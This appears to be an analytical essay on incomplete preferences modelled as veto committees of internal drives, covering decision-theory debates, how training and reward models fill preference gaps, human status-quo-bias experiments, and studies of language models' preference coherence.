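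One option is to let the members look ahead while they trade. If many vegetarians want to swap sausage for mushroom, a mushroom pizza has trading value beyond its taste. Each member should score it by what it is likely to lead to, so both may want it. The pizza loses this extra value as the last chance to find a vegetarian approaches, and loses it sooner if vegetarians turn out to be rare. A fixed ranking of toppings can't reflect these changes, so the committee's contract would have to specify a policy.

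The other is to say that the agent doesn't have to do the planning itself. A designer, natural selection or training might shape its preferences in advance, however short-sighted the agent is.

Thornley replied in the comments that the essay refutes only a short-sighted veto rule. An agent with gaps in its preferences can look ahead and follow his policy, which avoids dominated outcomes without filling the gaps. He argues that if the agent can see that a better outcome is available, it will take the route to it and needs no contract. If it can't, it won't know it has missed anything, so it will have no reason to change. Only an outside designer who sees more than the agent would have a reason to fill the gaps.

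Even a designer might gain nothing by giving the agent a fixed preference. In another of Thornley's examples, a short-sighted agent chooses between A and B, picking A with probability p. Half the time, choosing B would have led to A+, an improved version of A. The other half, choosing A would have led to B+, an improved version of B. The agent misses an improvement with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is one half whatever p is, so making it always prefer A or always prefer B would not reduce the probability of a miss. If the chance to reach A+ comes up 60% of the time, a fixed preference for B reduces that probability to 40%, but the agent then never ends up with plain A, which might matter for other reasons.

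Wentworth answered that in all these examples the agent is indifferent between keeping its gaps and filling them. He suspects this is because each example gives most possible trades a probability of zero, and that a richer world would favour filling them. Thornley concedes part of this. An agent normally resists changes to its preferences because they would lead it to choose things it now likes less. But filling a gap only changes its choices between options it doesn't rank now, so it has no obvious reason to resist. I think this is the weakest point in the case for stable gaps. It means that a slight pressure from elsewhere could be enough to make agents fill them, though it doesn't show that they will.

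### Who wants the contract?

Petersen objects that a commitment that appeals to the drives need not appeal to the agent as a whole. Wentworth suggested that an agent would commit itself to whatever its drives would negotiate, and Petersen asked for an example in which the agent itself strictly prefers the commitment to what it would otherwise have done. He doubts that such an example exists, because his theorem implies that an agent that follows his rule for plans can't predictably do better by its own preferences.

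The pizza example suggests that both of them are partly right. If John and David would otherwise use their vetoes, the whole committee prefers the contract, since it is better for both of them. But if an agent followed Petersen's rule and chose its plan before it knew which pizza it would start with, it would never have adopted the vetoes. It would have picked a plan that drops at least one of them completely. Of the many such plans, the best for David gives him 2.75 and John 1.5, and the best for John gives David 2 and John 2.25. Mutual concession lies in between.

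The agent as a whole doesn't rank these plans, so it has no reason to commit to one set of weights for the future. But David and John do care which plan it picks. Whether the agent settles on fixed weights may therefore depend on whether it contains parties who care, and we can't learn that from its preferences alone.

### Training as the designer

Training avoids several of these difficulties. Suppose developers train an agent with reinforcement learning, which adjusts it to earn more reward, and reward it with the sum of David's and John's scores. Mushroom is worth 3, anchovy 4 and pepperoni 5. The agent earns an average of 4 with the vetoes and 4.5 with full concession, whether the two starting pizzas are equally likely or anchovy comes up three times in four.

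In the second case, David would have refused full concession, but training doesn't need his consent. It favours any change that raises the total, even if one drive loses. It also doesn't need enforceable promises, because it writes the result into the agent's parameters. Training could therefore remove vetoes that the drives would have kept.

We can work out how strong this pressure is for a single swap. Suppose the agent has x, someone offers y, and y earns more reward by an amount ΔR. Let f be how often this situation comes up in training and v the probability that the agent refuses. Refusing costs it an average of f × v × ΔR. If the probability of refusing depends on an internal score z through the usual S-shaped (logistic) function, then raising z slightly changes the expected reward at a rate of

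−f × v(1 − v) × ΔR.

The minus sign means that training lowers z, so the agent refuses less often. This happens for every swap that raises the reward, including those that one drive would veto. The reward is also a single number, so it can't represent two options as incomparable.

The gaps may disappear even earlier, when developers turn people's judgements into a reward. Benavoli and colleagues trace the practice of forcing people to choose to a long tradition in statistics and machine learning, and think it makes the current alignment procedure "flawed from the start". Suppose a person always picks X+ over X but picks at random between Y and either of them. A common kind of reward model scores each answer and predicts that she will pick one answer over another with probability 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is the first answer's score minus the second's. If the data contain equal numbers of the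 three comparisons, the best-fitting scores are about 0.76 for X+, 0 for Y and −0.76 for X, so the model can fill the gap by ranking Y between X+ and X.

The model now predicts that she will pick X+ over Y 68% of the time and Y over X 68% of the time, although the true figure is 50% for both. A system that maximizes this reward would always pick X+ over Y and Y over X. It would have two preferences that the person lacks, because no set of single scores could fit her answers.

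### Why some gaps could survive

The formula for the training pressure also shows when a gap could last. If a situation never comes up in training, f is zero and there is no direct pressure against the veto. If the two options earn nearly the same reward, the pressure is weak. It is also weak if the agent almost always refuses, because the agent then rarely finds out what accepting would have earned. At a refusal rate of 99%, the pressure is about 25 times weaker than at 50%.

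Neural networks don't learn each situation separately, so an agent that learns to accept trade-offs in training may also accept them elsewhere, though it may not. Suppose an agent has two drives with vetoes, and the drives agree about every choice it meets in training. The vetoes don't reduce its reward in training, so it can do as well as an agent that adds up the two drives' scores. The two agents would behave differently only in unfamiliar situations where the drives disagree. Good performance on a single reward is therefore weak evidence that an agent has a complete ranking of its options.

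There may also be pressure to keep preferences incomplete. The researchers who compared vetoes to a prisoner's dilemma point out that each new preference could complete a cycle with the old ones, which would expose the agent to a money pump. An agent that can't check all its preferences against each other may do better to leave some pairs unranked. This risk doesn't arise for a system that scores every option with one number, but it could for one that learns its comparisons piecemeal.

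When there are several utilities, developers can give the AI system a separate payoff for each, as Benavoli and colleagues propose, instead of rewarding a single sum. Training could then accept only changes that raise at least one payoff and lower none, which is the veto rule applied to training. It would stop when no such change was left, and where it stopped would depend on where it had started. Thornley accepts that ordinary training may make complete preferences hard to avoid, but he answers that designers can deliberately train an agent to keep gaps in its preferences.

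## What behaviour would a veto committee show, and what else would look the same?

An observer who can't look inside an agent can still give it one option, offer to swap it for another, and record what it takes to make the agent accept. A veto committee responds to such offers in a recognisable way, but several simpler agents respond the same way, so the observer has to choose the offers carefully to tell them apart.

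### A worked case

Suppose an agent has two members and can hold X, Y or Z. A move from X to Y costs the first member 3 and benefits the second by 2. Both members value money equally, so a payment of 1 to the agent is worth 1 to each of them. Both also rate Z at 1 more than X. (The case and its arithmetic are the author's own.)

| Option | First member | Second member |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 0 |
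| Y | −3 | 2 |
| Z | 1 | 1 |

If the agent has X, the first member vetoes Y until the payment reaches 3. If it has Y, the second member vetoes X until the payment reaches 2. In general, the lowest payment that moves the committee from x to y equals the largest loss that any member would suffer:

P(x → y) = the largest value of uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y) for any member i

A negative price means that the agent will pay to make the move. If we assume, as before, that a veto leaves the agent with what it has, the rest of its behaviour follows:

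- Dependence on the starting point. Offered a free swap between X and Y, the agent keeps whichever it has.
- Refusal of small sweeteners. A payment of 1 or 2 won't move it from X to Y.
- A gap between buying and selling prices. Suppose the members value a mug at $7 and $11. The committee will pay no more than $7 for the mug, because the first member vetoes any higher price, and it won't sell for less than $11, because the second member vetoes any lower one.
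- Path dependence. A single payment of 3 moves the agent from X to Y, and it then stays at Y although nobody pays it anything more.
- No losing cycles. A round trip never costs a veto committee anything, and going from X to Y and back brings this one at least 5.
- Ready acceptance of changes that every drive favours. The agent moves from X to Z for nothing, and would pay up to 1 to do so.

### One scale and a switching cost

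Suppose instead that an agent has a single utility function that puts Y 0.5 below X, and that it loses 2.5 whenever it switches. It needs a payment of 0.5 + 2.5 = 3 to move from X to Y, and 2.5 − 0.5 = 2 to move back. The committee needs to be paid the same amounts, so we can't distinguish the two agents by offering them money to swap between X and Y.

Option Z can distinguish the committee from the second agent. If the second agent also rates Z at 1 above X, switching would leave it 1.5 worse off after the switching cost. Someone would therefore have to pay it 1.5 to accept an option it likes better, whereas the committee would pay up to 1 for the same option.

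The switching-cost account can still pass this test if the cost may differ from pair to pair, and for a committee of two this always works. The committee's prices match those of an agent that maximises the members' average utility and pays a switching cost of half the difference between their gains. For X and Y the gains are −3 and 2, which differ by 5, so the cost is 2.5. For X and Z the gains are equal, so the cost is zero. But a switching cost that depends on how much the members disagree is just another way to describe the vetoes.

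A stricter test is to improve Y in a way that matters only to the second member. The first member still loses 3 by switching to Y, so the committee refuses however large the improvement is. An agent that maximises the average and has a fixed switching cost of 2.5 will switch once the improvement reaches 6, because this raises the average by 3, which covers the original average loss of 0.5 and the switching cost. The test is difficult to run because the observer needs to know of something that only one drive wants.

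A participant in an online discussion, *Is the endowment effect due to incomparability*, argues for the simpler account. If not trading has some general benefit, such as avoiding regret, it should break exact ties and outweigh small preferences, so we don't need incomparability to explain why people keep what they have. This does explain refusals to swap X and Y, but such a benefit should also make people refuse small improvements like Z, and a veto shouldn't.

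### Telling vetoes from their rivals

Switching costs are only one alternative to vetoes. Each explanation below can also account for an agent that keeps what it has, but predicts at least one behaviour that vetoes don't.

| Rival explanation | Why the agent stays put | Observation that tells it from vetoes |
|---|---|---|
| Switching cost | Any change costs something | Offer a small improvement that every drive favours. The committee accepts it, but an agent with a large enough switching cost refuses. |
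| Loss aversion | Losses weigh more than equal gains | Keep adding a benefit that only one drive values. Enough of it outweighs the loss, but not a veto. |
| Omission bias | It would rather not act | Let inaction bring a change that every drive slightly dislikes. The committee acts to stop it, but an agent with omission bias may let it happen. |
| Indifference | It has no reason to swap | Add a cent to the new option. The indifferent agent swaps. |
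| Noise | It happened to choose that option | Repeat the offer from both starting points. Noise gives the same mix of final options from each, but the committee keeps what it has every time. |
| Inattention | It ignores the offer | Offer a large improvement that every drive favours. The inattentive agent ignores that too. |

The test for omission bias must use a change that every drive dislikes. If one drive welcomed the change, neither agent would act to prevent it, just as the pizza agent won't pay a cent to keep its pepperoni.

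An agent might also combine vetoes with one of the other explanations. If the committee had a switching cost of 1.2, it would refuse Z, but it would still refuse any benefit that only one member valued. So refusing a small improvement shows that something other than vetoes affects the agent's choices, but doesn't rule out vetoes. Passing every test wouldn't prove that the agent contains several drives either, because an agent with one goal and several estimates of the odds, like the one in Bewley's model, can follow the same rule.

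### Why forced choice hides the vetoes

Most of this behaviour depends on what the agent already has, and in a forced choice it has nothing to keep. Masatlioglu and Ok (2005), in *Rational choice with status quo bias*, proposed two related models that include a status quo and treat ordinary rational choice as a special case. Masatlioglu and Ok (2013), in *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments*, give a simpler version that comes very close to the veto rule. Their agent scores options on several criteria, u₁ to uₖ, and deals with two kinds of choice:

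- If it has no status quo, it picks the option with the highest total, u₁ + u₂ + … + uₖ.
- If it has a status quo x, it discards every option that scores below x on any criterion. It then picks the highest total from what is left, which always includes x.

They prove that an agent choosing from a finite set behaves this way exactly when its choices meet three conditions. Its choices must be consistent as long as the status quo stays the same. If it would leave x for y, it must choose y over x when it has neither, and keep y when y is its status quo. Finally, a status quo that it is always willing to leave must not affect what it picks instead. Masatlioglu and Uler tested this last condition in three experimental treatments, and 75% to 85% of their subjects met it.

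In the worked case, the totals are 2 for Z, 0 for X and −1 for Y. If the committee follows this rule in forced choices, it will always pick Z over X and X over Y, and an observer will conclude that it is an ordinary utility maximiser. Yet if it starts with Y, the option that loses every forced choice, it will refuse to give Y up for either of the others, because the second member would lose 2 by moving to X and 1 by moving to Z.

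A committee that picked at random in forced choices, or let one drive decide, wouldn't show the observer a refusal either.

The agent in Gerasimou's *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias* (2015) has a single acyclic ranking with gaps. If it has a status quo, it switches only to an option that it prefers to it and that nothing else on the menu beats. If it has no status quo, it picks an option that beats at least one other and loses to none, and it defers choosing if it can't rank any pair on the menu.

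His rule predicts that an agent that can't choose between X and Y will choose X when a slightly worse version of X is added to the menu, because X is now better than another option. Ravi Dhar and Itamar Simonson found a similar pattern in people. Adding an inferior option made the better option it resembled more popular, and the effect was stronger when people could put off choosing. Gerasimou reports that between 20% and 45% of people put off choosing in studies of this kind, though most of the evidence comes from questionnaires about hypothetical choices.

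He also shows that an agent that meets his main consistency conditions and never defers must have a complete ranking. An experiment that forbids deferral therefore rules out the behaviour that would reveal an incomplete ranking. Two research groups have tested what difference it makes to let people opt out.

In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues offered people real goods. They forced one group to choose and let the other pay a small cost to defer. When people in the second group did choose, their choices were generally more consistent than the first group's. A model with incomplete preferences also explained the second group's behaviour better than rational choice did. We would expect this if people choose inconsistently when forced to decide between options they cannot rank. But the greater consistency alone could have a simpler cause. People with complete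 but slightly unreliable rankings would also look more consistent if they deferred the hardest comparisons.

In the second experiment, described in *Towards Eliciting Weak or Incomplete Preferences in the Lab* (2021), 282 subjects chose among bundles of gift cards. They could select more than one bundle from a menu, which helps to separate a tie from a gap. According to *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, nearly 60% of the subjects fit one of three models well. Ordinary utility maximisation is one of the three, so we can't read that figure as the share of people whose preferences have gaps. Most experiments record only one pick from each menu. *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?* (Cajueiro and Ribeiro, 2025) proposes a test for data that show only some of the options a person would have accepted.

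### How people treat the status quo

The classic evidence comes from Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*. They gave a questionnaire to 486 students, mostly first-year MBA students. In one question, the student has inherited money and must choose an investment. Some students read a neutral version, in which the inheritance was cash. Others read that most of it was already in one of the investments, and that taxes and commissions on any change would be insignificant.

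The wording made a large difference to some answers. When students chose between four car colours, 22% picked red in the neutral version. That rose to 53% when red was the status quo, and fell to 15% when another colour was. Across all the questions, the fitted relationship was

share choosing an option as the status quo = 0.17 + 0.83 × its share in the neutral version,

and without the 0.17 for an option that competed with the status quo. If two options split the neutral vote evenly, making one of them the status quo would give it about 59%.

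We can't tell from these equations why the students kept the status quo. The averages fit inattention as well as they fit vetoes, because we would get the same figures if 17% of the students kept the status quo whatever it was and everyone else ignored it. Samuelson and Zeckhauser can largely rule out switching costs, since the questions either excluded them or left no room for them. They also point out that in a few questions a student might have assumed that somebody had picked the status quo for a good reason. An experimenter could remove that possibility by telling students that a coin toss had determined the status quo.

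Another question asked students to imagine running a consulting firm that could move between an older office and a newer, more convenient one, with the new landlord paying for the move. Those in the newer office wanted an average rent cut of 22.4% to move to the older one, while those in the older office would accept a rent increase equivalent to only 10.1% on the same base to move to the newer one.

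Samuelson and Zeckhauser take the midpoint, about 16% of the rent, as the true value of the newer office. They treat the distance from the midpoint to either price as a cost of leaving the status quo, which is 38% of that value. A committee whose members valued the newer office at 10.1% and 22.4% of the rent would give the same answers. The question offered no third office that was better in every way, so we can't tell from the answers which account is right. Different students answered the two versions, so the gap is between group averages and may not exist within every person.

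They also looked for path dependence. Students leased aircraft for a regional airline over two years, with a good economic forecast for one year and a bad one for the other. They could change the lease between years at no cost. In the version with the clearest results, 75 students got the good forecast first and 50 got the bad one first.

| Forecast | Chose a large fleet in year one | Chose a large fleet in year two, after the opposite forecast |
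|---|---|---|
| Good | 87% | 66% |
| Bad | 62% | 79% |

Students given a bad forecast were more likely to want a large fleet if they had already leased aircraft in a good year. But the effect was not significant in two of the four versions of this test, and in one of those two a difference was in the opposite direction.

The same study also looked at real decisions at Harvard University, which had 9,185 employees enrolled in eight health plans in 1986. Only about 3% of employees changed plan in a typical year. The others might have liked the plans they had, so Samuelson and Zeckhauser compared new and long-standing employees of the same age. Among those aged 32 to 41, 33% of those who had enrolled before 1980 were in Blue Cross/Blue Shield, the oldest leading plan, compared with 12% of new employees.

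People did move when the change was small enough. In 1985, 466 employees soon switched from the standard Blue Cross plan to a new low-cost version. The new version kept their free choice of doctor and lowered their premiums, but had a higher deductible. This resembles the test with option Z, because people who had stayed away from rival plans accepted a change that removed one obvious objection. It isn't a clean test, since the higher deductible could have drawn an objection of its own. One new version of a familiar plan is also easier to evaluate than several unfamiliar plans.

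Keeping the same option for years isn't by itself evidence of bias. Only 28% of surveyed members of a retirement scheme for academics had ever changed how they split their contributions between bonds and shares, although changing was free. But new members mostly chose much the same split as old ones.

### Vetoes or loss aversion?

Psychologists and economists have usually explained such findings by loss aversion. In Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's model, people judge an outcome by how it differs from what they have, and a loss weighs more than an equal gain. In an experiment by Jack Knetsch, about half the participants picked the first of two goods when they had neither, while about 90% of those who already had it kept it. A loss-averse person keeps it because giving it up hurts more than getting the other good pleases, whereas a committee keeps it because one drive prefers it and vetoes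 the trade. Both accounts also explain the office prices.

Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, objects to explanations in which preferences change with possessions. These explanations treat one person with different possessions as several agents, which makes it impossible to say whether a trade made that person better off. He argues that incomplete but unchanging preferences can explain the same behaviour. In his later book *Economics without Preferences*, he considers people who are "of several minds" about a trade-off and may follow the veto rule, requiring all their conflicting attitudes to agree before they leave the status quo. He expects such people to have a range of values for a good, so that losing a little of it matters more to them than gaining a little. That would look like loss aversion even if no drive weighed losses more heavily than gains.

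Loss aversion and the veto account sometimes predict different choices. Masatlioglu and Ok construct a case in which loss aversion makes a person less attached to something because she has it. A gain of m dollars is worth m^0.8 to her, and a mug is worth 1 to gain and 2 to lose. Starting with nothing, she picks a mug and $100 over $103, since 1 + 100^0.8 is about 40.8, slightly more than 103^0.8. Once she has the mug and the $100, someone offers her $103 for them. The extra $3 now counts as a separate gain worth 3^0.8, or about 2.4, which exceeds the loss of 2, so she accepts. If an agent that follows their veto-like rule picks one option over another when it has neither, it won't later swap the first for the second.

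*Choices without preferences* (2025), an article in *Psychological Review*, is a newer attempt to replace loss aversion as an explanation. It divides a decision into evaluation, in which a person compares the options, and implementation, in which she acts on the comparison. If evaluation doesn't rank two options, she still needs a policy, and keeping the status quo is a safe one. Earlier work attributed the endowment effect, the tendency to ask more for something one owns than one would pay for it, to loss aversion. The article attributes it to this caution instead. It applies the same analysis to sunk costs and to "coherent arbitrariness", in which a person's first choice is arbitrary but later ones stay consistent with it.

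The article's supplement reports a test with 470 undergraduates, who saw a picture of a university mug. Some imagined owning it and gave the lowest price at which they would sell. Others gave the highest price at which they would buy. Two more groups owned nothing and imagined choosing between the mug and some money. One gave the amount above which they would take the money, and the other gave the amount below which they would take the mug.

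| Question | Average answer |
|---|---|
| Sell the mug above | $11.23 |
| Buy the mug below | $7.02 |
| Take the money above | $9.50 |
| Take the mug below | $7.36 |

The sellers and buyers show the usual gap. But the two groups that owned nothing also differ, by $2.14, and loss aversion doesn't obviously explain that, because neither had a mug to lose. *Choices without preferences* explains both gaps by a reluctance to commit when the value is unclear.

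The gap between selling and buying prices is about twice as large, at $4.21. The difference between the two gaps fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.079), so owning the mug may well widen the gap, and loss aversion could account for the increase, though all the trades were imaginary.

The gap among people who own nothing isn't evidence of conflicting drives either. The study borrowed its wording from an earlier one, in which Italian participants said on average that a man is tall if he is at least 181.5 cm, while others said that he is not tall if he is at most 160.5 cm. A veto is an implausible explanation for that 21 cm gap. People seem to avoid committing themselves in borderline cases, and a single vague standard is enough to make them do so.

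The supplement also reports simulations that test whether keeping the status quo is a good policy for an agent with gaps in its preferences. Each simulated agent held two goods, rated every good on two attributes, and had a preference between goods only when the attributes didn't conflict, which makes it a veto committee with two members. Over 50 offers, an agent that declined every trade its preferences didn't require often ended up with better goods than one that settled unranked cases at random. It ended up with worse goods in only 0.24% of a million runs.

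A third policy made arbitrary choices at first and then treated them as precedents. With perfect memory, it beat the status quo policy in 0.34% of runs and never lost, presumably because it sometimes completed the kind of detour that vetoes block. When each precedent had a 1% chance of being lost each round, the status quo policy sometimes did better, and at 10% it had a large advantage. An agent with a poor memory therefore has a reason to keep the status quo, whether the gaps in its preferences come from conflicting drives or from something else.

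Masatlioglu and Ok cite findings that the gap between buying and selling prices disappears among experienced traders. This is a problem for both explanations, because the standard model of loss aversion predicts a gap for every trade, and a veto committee produces one whenever its members value a good differently. One possible answer is that a dealer buys mugs to resell them, so every drive values a mug at its market price and none has a reason to object. The veto explanation would then predict that the gap returns when the same dealer is offered something to keep.

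## Do language models' choices fit one ranking, several, or a partial one?

Researchers can ask a language model to make thousands of choices between pairs of outcomes, far more than an economist can usually collect from one person. Most of their experiments force the model to pick one of the two, so there is no status quo for a veto to preserve. But a large set of forced choices can still show whether one ranking explains the model's answers and, if not, which answers it fails to explain.

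Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) established the method for this work in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and tested 23 models on them. In each question, they described two events, asked the model which it would prefer, and told it to reply with only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the options because some models favour one letter regardless of which event it labels. Since 500 events make 124,750 pairs, they used a program to select the most informative ones to test.

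They then fitted a Thurstonian model to the answers. It gives each event a score that varies from one answer to the next, around an average μ and with a spread σ. The probability that the language model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a number. If these scores predict choices that weren't used in the fit, then one ranking, the order of the averages, describes the language model well.

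More capable models (those with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge) came closer to this ideal. They picked the same event more consistently, and the fitted scores predicted their choices more accurately. They also had fewer cycles. In the largest models, under 1% of triples formed a cycle, compared with 25% if every choice were a coin toss. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models. All 23 models date from 2024 or earlier, so applying the finding to the systems of late 2026 requires assuming that the trend continued.

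### Why a confident choice doesn't show completeness

Mazeika and colleagues mention that an agent might leave some pairs undecided, but their prompt gives the model no way to do so. Instead, they use decisiveness as a proxy for completeness, treating a model's preferences as closer to complete when it picks the same event more reliably.

This proxy can be wrong in both directions. A model that splits its answers evenly between two outcomes may have complete preferences, because it may rank them as exactly equal. A model that always gives the same answer may still have gaps in its preferences. Masatlioglu and Ok's agent, for example, looks like an ordinary utility maximiser in forced choices, and its gaps show only when it already has an option it can keep.

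The Thurstonian model can also fit choices closely when there is a gap in the preferences, because it allows some events to have noisier scores than others. In the usual sweetening pattern, an agent always picks X+ over X but picks at random between Y and either of them. If X has an average score of 0 and X+ an average of 1, each with a spread of 0.2, and Y has an average of 0.5 with a spread of 10, the model predicts that the agent picks X+ over X more than 99.9% of the time, Y over X 52% of the time, and X+ over Y 52% of the time. These predictions nearly match the agent's choices, but the model ranks Y between X and X+, and the agent has no such ranking. An unusually large spread might be a sign of a gap, but it could also mean that the language model's answers depend on how a question describes the event.

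One example from Mazeika and colleagues comes close to a sweetening test. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It always took the money when the amount was $10,000 and always took the car when the amount was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret "always A" as a learned way to express indifference, and they show that the fitted scores predict new choices better if such answers count as an even split.

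An agent that can't rank the money against the car would also produce an even split. The changes in the amount were too large to distinguish this from indifference. If GPT-4o were exactly indifferent at $3,000, it should take the money at $3,001. If it couldn't rank $3,000 against the car, it might keep answering "A" at $2,500 and $3,500, although it would presumably take $3,500 over $2,500 every time. At $10,000, we would expect it to take the money in either case.

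### Testing for more than one ranking

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, suggest that a model's inconsistent answers come from several internally consistent rankings. They tested seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on four tasks with 50 items each. In each task, the models had to pick one of two options: the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should kill, the US city with more people, or the isotope with the longer half-life. Every pair appeared in both orders and under four wordings of the instructions.

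Their first test needs no assumption about how many rankings there are. Let p(i, j) be the share of answers in which the model picks i over j. If the answers come from one score per item, plus noise that is equally large for every item, then they must satisfy strong stochastic transitivity:

if p(i, j) and p(j, k) are both at least ½, then p(i, k) is at least as large as the larger of the two.

For example, a model that picks i over j 80% of the time and j over k 70% of the time must pick i over k at least 80% of the time. Chawla and colleagues averaged the shortfalls from this minimum over all triples of items. They then simulated a thousand sets of answers from a single noisy ranking fitted to the same data, and checked how often the simulations fell as far short as the model did.

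On almost every task, almost every model's choices departed from a single ranking by more than noise could explain. GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. The excess remained when Chawla and colleagues analysed each wording and each order of the options separately, so differences in wording or order cannot fully explain it. Its size varied greatly. For Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, it averaged only 0.0002, which is statistically significant but far too small to matter.

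The result doesn't exclude every kind of single ranking, because a single ranking can fail the test if the noise differs from item to item. Chawla and colleagues list the Thurstonian model of *Utility Engineering* among those that their test covers, but that model allows such differences. If we lower Y's average in the example above from 0.5 to −0.5, the agent picks X over Y 52% of the time, X+ over Y 56% of the time, and X+ over X more than 99.9% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity would require it to pick X+ over Y at least as often as it picks X+ over X.

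A partial ranking can also fall short on this test. An agent that always picks X+ over X, but picks Y half the time against either of them, falls short by 0.5 on this triple. We can therefore use the test to rule out that a model's answers come from one evenly noisy ranking, but not to distinguish several rankings from one with gaps.

### How many orderings fit

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture, which works as follows for each answer:

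1. The mixture picks one of up to five orderings at random, ordering k with probability πₖ.
2. With probability αₖ it ignores that ordering and tosses a coin.
3. Otherwise it picks i over j with probability 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is i's score minus j's score in ordering k.

They added the coin toss because language models often refuse hard moral choices or reply that they are picking at random. To count the orderings, they use exp(−Σ πₖ log πₖ), which is 1 when one ordering has all the weight and 5 when five share it equally. Human answers to the moral dilemmas gave three orderings with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%, for an effective count of 2.57. The counts for the language models were:

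| Model | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

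(An asterisk marks a fit that did not converge well.)

On moral dilemmas, the number of orderings ranges from 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. The highest counts are the least certain, because the mixture allows only five orderings. When Chawla and colleagues tested their method on artificial data, it reliably recovered up to four orderings but did worse with five.

A model can have a count of 1.00 even when one ordering doesn't explain its answers. Gemma 4 31B had that count on moral dilemmas but still failed the transitivity test. OLMo 3 7B on half-lives and DeepSeek-R1 14B on moral dilemmas both exceeded the violations expected from one noisy ranking by about 0.077, but the mixture gave OLMo a count of 1.00 and DeepSeek a count of 4.89. Many of OLMo's violations must therefore come from something other than a mixture of orderings, possibly gaps or uneven noise.

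The mixture helps predict new choices. Chawla and colleagues set aside a fifth of the pairs at a time, fitted the mixture to the rest, and used it to predict the answers to the pairs they had set aside. In most cases the mixture did at least as well as a single ordering, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and half-lives.

Some of the orderings look like values. The main human ordering on the moral dilemmas ranks sparing children and pregnant women above sparing executives and criminals, while the second human ordering ranks sparing doctors and executives above sparing children and pregnant women. Gemma 4 31B's single ordering resembles the main human one, with a rank correlation of 0.68. Gemma 3 12B has two orderings, and neither matches either human ordering.

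The orderings for factual questions can't be values, since a city's population isn't a matter of taste. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranks Denver 3rd by population among the 50 cities in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion. These orderings are more like conflicting beliefs, and better information about Denver should bring them into agreement.

Even where the orderings look like values, the mixture isn't a veto committee, because one ordering decides each answer and the others don't have to agree. Chawla and colleagues say they claim only that models behave *as if* they had several orderings, without implying a mechanism. They had no independent evidence for the orderings, such as a study of the models' internal activity.

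A mixture can also imitate a gap exactly. Suppose a model uses the ordering X+, X, Y for half of its answers and Y, X+, X for the other half. It always picks X+ over X and splits evenly on the other two pairs, just as an agent with a gap would if it tossed a coin. We could separate the two by asking about X against Y and X+ against Y in one reply. An agent that tosses a coin each time will pick X over Y and also Y over X+ in a quarter of its replies. A model that uses one ordering for the whole reply never will. (It would be a weak test, because a model might simply make its second answer consistent with its first.)

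The fitted orderings could still help us find vetoes, since the pairs they rank differently are the ones to test with a status quo. Chawla and colleagues didn't run such a test, and they discarded any reply that didn't name one of the two options, including refusals, which an agent with gaps in its preferences might well produce.

### Rankings that predict choices but not effort

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) found that a single ranking predicted each model's choices within a domain very well. Zhou and Ackerman asked seven models to choose between outcomes in four domains and fitted a Thurstonian ranking for each model in each domain. The 28 rankings predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and the worst predicted 88.9%.

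Some of these choices were probably easy to predict. In three of the four domains, the outcomes were numbers of lives saved (among followers of different religions, for example), and a model that prefers to save more lives will be fairly predictable. But the fourth domain consisted of policy proposals, and the rankings still predicted 92.1% of the choices.

This doesn't contradict the failures of transitivity that Chawla and colleagues found, because the two studies measured different things. One ranking can correctly predict which option a model usually picks in almost every pair, but not how consistently the model picks it. Suppose a model picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 60% of the time. The ranking A, B, C correctly predicts the more common answer for every pair, but strong stochastic transitivity requires the model to pick A over C at least 90% of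 the time, so the model falls short by 30 percentage points.

Zhou and Ackerman then used the ranked outcomes as incentives. They asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and to translate from Chinese into English. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. In one version of the prompt, the outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking, and in the other it came from the bottom third. A panel of three language models compared 8,400 pairs of texts without seeing which outcomes had been promised.

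The better reward made almost no difference. Texts written for a highly ranked outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.7% to 53.6%, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear effect. Zhou and Ackerman repeated the experiment with other changes to the prompt:

| Change to the prompt | Comparisons won by the changed version |
|---|---|
| A highly ranked reward instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
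| An appeal to do well because the competition matters | 76.8% |
| "World-class" instead of "skilled" in the model's role | 61.2% |
| A harmful cause as the reward instead of none | 40.5% |

The appeal for effort had a clear effect in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the models could write better and the judges could tell. The drop for harmful causes shows that a promised reward can matter, at least when training has probably taught the model to avoid the cause. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices aren't evidence that the preferred outcomes motivate a model.

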